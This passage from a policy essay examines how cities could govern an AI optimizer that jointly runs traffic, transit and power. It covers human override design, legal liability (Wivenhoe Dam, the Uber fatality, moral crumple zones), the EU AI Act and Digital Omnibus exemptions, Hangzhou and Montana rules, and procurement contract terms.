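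CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can work without a continuous connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features. Vendors should tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give bad advice or take the wrong action. A city should put these conditions in the contract, because it will have little leverage once its services depend on the product.

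Attackers could also target the override system. A false emergency order could put every service into its fallback state, while falsified measurements could keep a real problem below the threshold for an override. The data used to decide on an override should therefore come partly from sensors outside the optimizer's control. One engineer could be allowed to stop a single zone immediately, while stopping the whole city would require a second person's confirmation. Each site also needs a physical switch that works when the network is down. Florida's transport department already allows staff to set traffic signals flashing with a manual switch at any time.

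## Who is legally answerable

A plan for stopping the optimizer names who may intervene in an emergency, but someone also has to answer for the harm done before they intervene. On the imagined hot evening, a resident whose oxygen machine stops during a power cut might have a claim against the city, the utility or a software company. A cleaner who loses a shift because the late bus never came probably has no legal claim and would have to complain to a councillor. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law for single services or products, so it is rather poorly suited to a system that trades one service against another.

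### Many hands and the nearest operator

At least seven parties would shape what a joint optimizer does.

| Party | What it decides | Who can question it |
|---|---|---|
| City council | The aims, the limits and whether to adopt the system | Voters, auditors, courts |
| City departments | Timetables and service rules | The council |
| Electricity utility | Feeder limits and the order of power cuts | The energy regulator |
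| Platform vendor | How the aims become code, and when to update it | The city, under the contract |
| Model supplier | How the underlying AI model behaves | The vendor, under a separate contract |
| Operator on shift | Whether to intervene | The employer and, after an accident, investigators |
| Regulator | Which rules to enforce, and how strictly | The legislature and courts |

The model supplier may have no contract with the city, so the council could have to send its questions through the vendor.

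Responsibility can remain hard to assign even with better records when several parties contribute to a failure, which is known as the problem of many hands. Suppose a power cable has 1 MW of spare capacity. The vendor's demand forecast is 0.4 MW too low, the utility has recorded the cable's capacity as 0.5 MW higher than it is, and the transport department has left 0.3 MW of bus charging out of its timetable. The errors add up to 1.2 MW, so the cable overloads and the power goes out. Correcting any one error would have prevented the power cut, so each party caused it, but each can truthfully say that its error alone would have been harmless.

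Bovens's four ways of assigning responsibility lead to different results. Blaming the official at the top is quick, but the mayor could not have known about any of the errors. Dividing the blame by contribution is fairer but much slower, because it requires records from all three organisations. Making one party pay for everyone compensates the victim, though it may punish whoever has the best insurance. If the public body that adopted the system is held responsible as a whole, residents know whom to sue or question, and that body can recover money from the others.

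In practice, the human operator may get the blame when an automated system causes an accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that an operator who had little control over the system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system's reputation.

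In 2018, a pedestrian in Arizona became the first to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver and decided that the company, Uber, was not criminally liable. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly and for using software that did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

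Elish's few detailed cases show how the pattern arises but not how common it is. A joint optimizer would create good conditions for it, because an operator who spends three minutes on each approval is recorded as approving 20 decisions an hour, while the person who chose the optimizer's weights months earlier may not appear in any log.

### Wivenhoe Dam

Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River in Australia, provides the closest real test of how a written objective affects the people who operate under it, although no AI was involved. The dam stores drinking water and keeps spare capacity for holding back floods. During a storm, its engineers must decide how much water to release and when.

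The 2009 version of the engineers' flood manual ranked the safety of the dam first, protecting urban areas second and minimizing disruption to rural life, mainly from flooded bridges, third. It turned this ranking into strategies based on the lake's level. Up to 68.5 metres, the engineers' main concern was keeping rural bridges open. Between 68.5 and 74 metres, it was protecting urban areas. If they expected the lake to pass 74 metres, they had to protect the dam, with no upper limit on releases.

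The engineers therefore followed the lowest of these three objectives first. That makes sense in a small flood, which threatens neither the city nor the dam. But water held back to keep a bridge open fills space that the engineers may need two days later to protect Brisbane. In practice, how far they put the city ahead of the bridges depended on how much they trusted the forecast, which the ranking could not determine.

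Very heavy rain fell in January 2011. On 11 January the lake rose past 74 metres, and that evening releases peaked at about 7,500 cubic metres a second. The river peaked in Brisbane two days later, after flooding thousands of homes and businesses.

The engineers came under scrutiny first. The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry concluded in March 2012 that they had not used the manual to choose their strategies, and that their report on the flood was misleading about which strategy had applied when. It referred three of them to the state's misconduct commission, which cleared them that August. The inquiry had heard expert evidence that the releases had achieved close to the best possible result under the manual.

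About 6,800 flood victims then sued three public bodies: the dam's owner, Seqwater; another water company, SunWater; and the State of Queensland. In November 2019 Justice Robert Beech-Jones of the New South Wales Supreme Court found that the engineers had been negligent. The manual required them to use the best available forecasts, but they planned largely around rain that had already fallen, and so released too little water before the worst of the storm. He assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state.

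SunWater and the state settled for A$440 million. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021, after the other two defendants had paid, the New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the judgment against it. Under Queensland law, professionals are not negligent if they act in a way that a significant number of respected practitioners widely accept as competent. The court held that departing from the manual did not by itself prove that the engineers had fallen below that standard.

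The manual helped the engineers show that the state had approved the ranking, so nobody could fairly accuse them of inventing a preference for bridges. It also exposed them, because lawyers could compare every decision with it, hour by hour, years later. A loose phrase such as "best forecast" then mattered as much as the ranking.

Elish's argument fits the inquiry better than it fits the lawsuit. Three engineers spent months under suspicion of misconduct, but the claims for compensation were made against institutions. Civil law often works this way, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence.

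An optimizer would follow its written objective much more exactly than people follow a manual, so a court would spend less time on whether anyone had departed from it. The court would ask whether the objective was reasonable and whether the operator should have intervened. An operator could be blamed for letting a harmful plan run, but also for stopping a plan that would have worked, because that departs from an objective the council approved. A city could reduce this risk by promising in advance not to discipline anyone who orders an override in good faith and records the reason.

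The test that protected Seqwater from liability would also be hard to apply, because it relies on what respected practitioners accept, and nobody has yet run a joint optimizer for a whole city. In the first lawsuit, experts on dams, grids or traffic signals could each describe good practice in their own field, but not good practice for weighing the needs of one field against those of another.

### Building reasonableness into the software

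Mushkani proposes bringing the legal standard into the system before anything goes wrong. Courts in the English-speaking world have long judged carelessness by what a "reasonable person" would have done. In a 1947 US case, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

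*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a second meter at the eastern substation would cost €20,000 a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that a false reading causes a power cut that does €2 million of harm. The expected annual loss is €40,000, so the city should buy the meter. But if the calculation measures harm by lost wages and damaged property, the same power cut in a poorer district might do only €900,000 of harm. The expected loss would then be €18,000, and the city could reasonably do without the meter. Choosing a value for *L* in the formula therefore raises the same questions as choosing a weight.

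Mushkani's "Urban Reasonableness Layer" would have four stages. Software would turn a request and its sensor data into a structured description, then look up the relevant bylaws and court decisions, along with standards that residents had set over several months of online discussion. An assessor would compare the plan with these and penalise it if it fell short. The penalties would then feed into the rewards from which the system learns. If a flood-response system planned to send traffic through disadvantaged neighbourhoods, for example, the assessor would penalise the plan until it met the agreed fairness limits.

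Residents' standards would be valuable in a field with no established practice, since a court could treat them as evidence of what the city had considered acceptable. The automatic assessor is the weaker half of the proposal, partly because its penalties would be weighed against other goals and would not rule out any plan. Two courts also disagreed about the same dam engineers after years of expert evidence, so a program is unlikely to find a single reasonable answer in a few seconds. Using the assessor to refer doubtful plans to a person would be safer. Mushkani presents the design as exploratory and suggests starting with one service.

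### Whether an optimizer counts under EU law

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. It distinguishes providers, who supply AI systems, from deployers, who use them, and most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category (Annex III, point 2, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) covers AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity; it does not list parcel deliveries.

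A vendor could argue that an optimizer is not a safety component because its purpose is to save time and energy. The EU strengthened that argument in July 2026 with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and optimizing performance does not count as a safety function.

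The amended articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), withdraw much of that concession. Software used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimization, is not a safety component. But if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, it counts as a safety component regardless of what the vendor calls it. It would be hard to argue that a system able to shut off traffic signals or cut energy to homes poses no such danger when it fails.

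The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of high-risk traffic systems. One monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. Another gives some road users priority over others, which is high-risk because a malfunction could cause gridlock or obstruct ambulances. A platform that only analyses traffic flow does not count as high-risk.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts electricity software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. It excludes software that detects anomalies for an operator to check, and software that forecasts imbalances, even though it accepts that a bad forecast can affect grid stability. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the guidelines as meaning that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, but this is hard to reconcile with the excluded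 examples, several of which rely on a person making the final decision. A vendor could therefore try to avoid the high-risk class by presenting an optimizer as advice to the control room, even if an overloaded operator approved nearly everything it proposed.

The Commission also excludes demand forecasting because other equipment handles the core safety functions. By that reasoning, a city that improves its protection with conflict monitors and relays strengthens the vendor's case that the optimizer is not high-risk. The traffic-light example weakens this argument, since signals have conflict monitors too.

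Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk only if its deployer is also an organisation that the state has designated as a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same software could therefore be high-risk when the utility uses it and unregulated when the transport department does. The guidelines are not law, and Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

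A joint optimizer that directly controls traffic signals and power cuts would probably count as high-risk if its deployer is a critical entity. The larger gap concerns systems that work as intended. The rule about dangerous failures would apply much more easily to a faulty meter than to an unfair objective, because an optimizer whose weights direct every power cut to the eastern districts has not malfunctioned.

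### What the category exempts

The infrastructure category carries fewer duties towards the public than most other high-risk categories.

| Article | Subject | Treatment of infrastructure safety components |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Human oversight | Included |
| 27 | Assessing effects on fundamental rights before use | Exempt |
| 49 | Registration | National register instead of the EU database |
| 86 | Explaining a decision to the person affected | Exempt |

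*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. People must be able to stop the system in a safe state, so a city needs a tested fallback. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign competent people to the oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules make the designer share responsibility with the operator, which partly answers Elish's concern that operators are blamed for failures they had little control over. They do not limit how many decisions one person may have to oversee.

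Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes public bodies assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it, but the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* shows that the duty excludes everything in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. A joint optimizer decides who goes without power or a bus, and the assessment exists to examine that sort of decision. The exclusion might be acceptable for a simpler system, such as a pressure sensor in a water pipe.

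Providers of most high-risk systems register them in an EU database, and public authorities register their use of them. The European Commission's *Article 49* sends infrastructure systems to national registers instead, and doesn't specify whether residents may read those registers. Security is a plausible reason, since a public list could help an attacker choose targets.

Someone who loses power cannot use the Act to demand an explanation either, because the European Commission's *Article 86* excludes point 2. EU data protection law has a separate right to an explanation, which takes precedence where it applies, according to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. That right covers automated decisions about a person. An optimizer that disconnects a feeder is making a decision about a cable, even though 900 households lose power as a result.

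Residents have some remedies. The law firm Steptoe notes that anyone with grounds to think the Act has been infringed can complain to the national market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a system through that authority. Cities may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the Omnibus does not require them to look for bias.

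A city that let its optimizer dispatch ambulances would have to carry out the rights assessment and enter the system in the EU database. Point 5 of Annex III covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, and the exemptions for point 2 do not extend to it. The city could avoid both duties by having the optimizer only clear the road for ambulances. It is unclear whether an assessment of a combined system must also cover power cuts, but a city would do well to assume that it must.

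None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that switched on an optimizer in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* notes that until the duties begin, network operators must still follow EU law on cybersecurity and resilience, as well as energy law.

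### Hangzhou and the United States

Hangzhou's regulation on its City Brain platform took effect on 1 March 2021. The EU regulates AI mainly as a product that companies sell, whereas Hangzhou's regulation is addressed to government departments and is meant mainly to promote the platform. Departments must connect to City Brain, share their data, protect personal information and keep offline services for residents who prefer them.

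Officials who neglect these duties answer mostly to their superiors. This can work quickly, and it gives the city a clear chain of command, which the seven parties in a European city might lack. It offers little to a resident who suspects that the traffic signals favour other districts. China's national law on personal information, also from 2021, does let people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. As in Europe, that right applies more readily to a refused loan than to the timing of traffic signals.

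Montana is one of the few US states with a law on AI control of critical infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, requires the deployer of such a system to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognized standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. The deployer has to write this policy after deploying the system, which is too late to inform the decision to deploy it. Residents also can't learn from the policy how the system treats them.

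The rest of the Montana act limits government restrictions on the private use of computing, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A city can presumably still set conditions when it buys a system, but it might face a legal challenge if it tried to impose them on a private delivery company. California took a more cautious first step in 2024 with SB 896, under which the state's emergency office analyses the threats generative AI poses to critical infrastructure.

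Ordinary negligence law fills some of the gap. In many US states, a city can be liable for carelessness in carrying out its policies but is immune from claims about the discretionary policy choices themselves. Leaving a broken meter in service for six months would probably count as carelessness, while giving bus passengers priority over air conditioning would probably count as a policy choice. Residents who object to the weights behind that choice would then have to vote the council out, and to do that they need to know what the weights are.

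### What the contract decides

Much of this depends on the contract, which the city can write before any court or regulator is involved. EU law provides a starting point. Under the Omnibus, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI models or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. They can face fines if they don't. This would help the vendor get answers from the model supplier.

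An organisation that puts ordinary software to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then hand over documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that the software was not to become high-risk. If a city bought an "efficiency tool" on those terms and later used it to decide on power cuts, the city would take on the provider's duties without any right to the vendor's documents. A buyer can prevent this by requiring high-risk compliance in the tender. McCann FitzGerald notes that deployers may do so without revealing whether they are critical entities.

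The city should keep its own copy of the logs, in a format its staff can read without the vendor's help. Six months is too short a time to keep them. The Wivenhoe judgment came almost nine years after the flood, and a resident may take a year just to find a lawyer. If the vendor holds the only copy, it may lawfully have deleted the evidence by then.

A contract clause that lets only the council change the weights is not enough, because a software update can change who loses power without changing any weight, for example by forecasting demand differently. The contract could also require the vendor to run each new version on data from 20 difficult past evenings and report any district whose power cuts or waiting times changed by more than 5%. The city would approve the update only after seeing the results.

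The city should have the right to choose the auditor and run its own test cases. Its audit rights should also cover the model supplier, because the vendor may be unable to explain a decision even if it cooperates fully.

Vendors usually cap their liability. If the cap equals one year's fee of €3 million and a failure causes €20 million of damage for which the city is liable, taxpayers pay the other €17 million. Vendors have a fair argument for a cap, since few companies could insure themselves against every loss in a city, and those that could would charge for it. A sensible compromise is to keep the cap for honest mistakes and remove it for acts entirely within the vendor's control, such as deleting logs or installing an update without approval.

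A liability cap in the contract binds only the city and the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, bars manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to people injured by a defective product. It also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once the victim shows that the claim is plausible. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so it would help the resident with the oxygen machine but not the cleaner who lost a shift.

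The city's ability to enforce the rest of the contract depends on the exit terms. If replacing the platform would cost €8 million, the vendor can charge an extra €1.5 million a year for five years and the city will still save money by staying. The contract should therefore fix the price of leaving, give the city its data and settings in a usable form, and require the vendor to keep the system running while a replacement is tested.

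### The case for vendor secrecy

Vendors have reasons to keep some things confidential. A competitor could copy software that took years to develop. An attacker could use a detailed map of which power feeder supplies which traffic signals. A delivery firm that knew the exact formula for setting priority might report false urgency to get its vans through first. Some companies might also refuse to bid if they had to publish everything, leaving the city with fewer and perhaps worse systems to choose from.

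These reasons for secrecy apply much more strongly to the code and the network details than to the weights. The weights express the city's policy, so a vendor who wants to own them is claiming a trade secret in a public decision. Results by district are not the vendor's invention either. The risk of manipulation is the best argument for withholding a particular figure, but the city could still publish it after a delay, or publish the ranking without the exact numbers.

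A US court made a similar distinction in 2017, when teachers in Houston challenged a formula that their school district used to rate them. The vendor treated the formula as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. The judge let their constitutional claim go forward and reasoned that if secret scoring is unfair, the remedy is to overturn the public agency's policy and leave the trade secret alone. People have stronger legal protection against losing a job than against a two-hour power cut, so residents could not count on the same result. But the reasoning suits a city well, because the city can decline to use a secret system without forcing the vendor to disclose how it works.

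For the remaining material, an independent auditor can inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the conclusions. The dispute over Waymo's stoppage data suggests that the parties should settle these terms before launch. The agreement should also name who decides when the vendor and the auditor disagree about what is secret. If the vendor decides, the auditor may have to withhold its most important finding.
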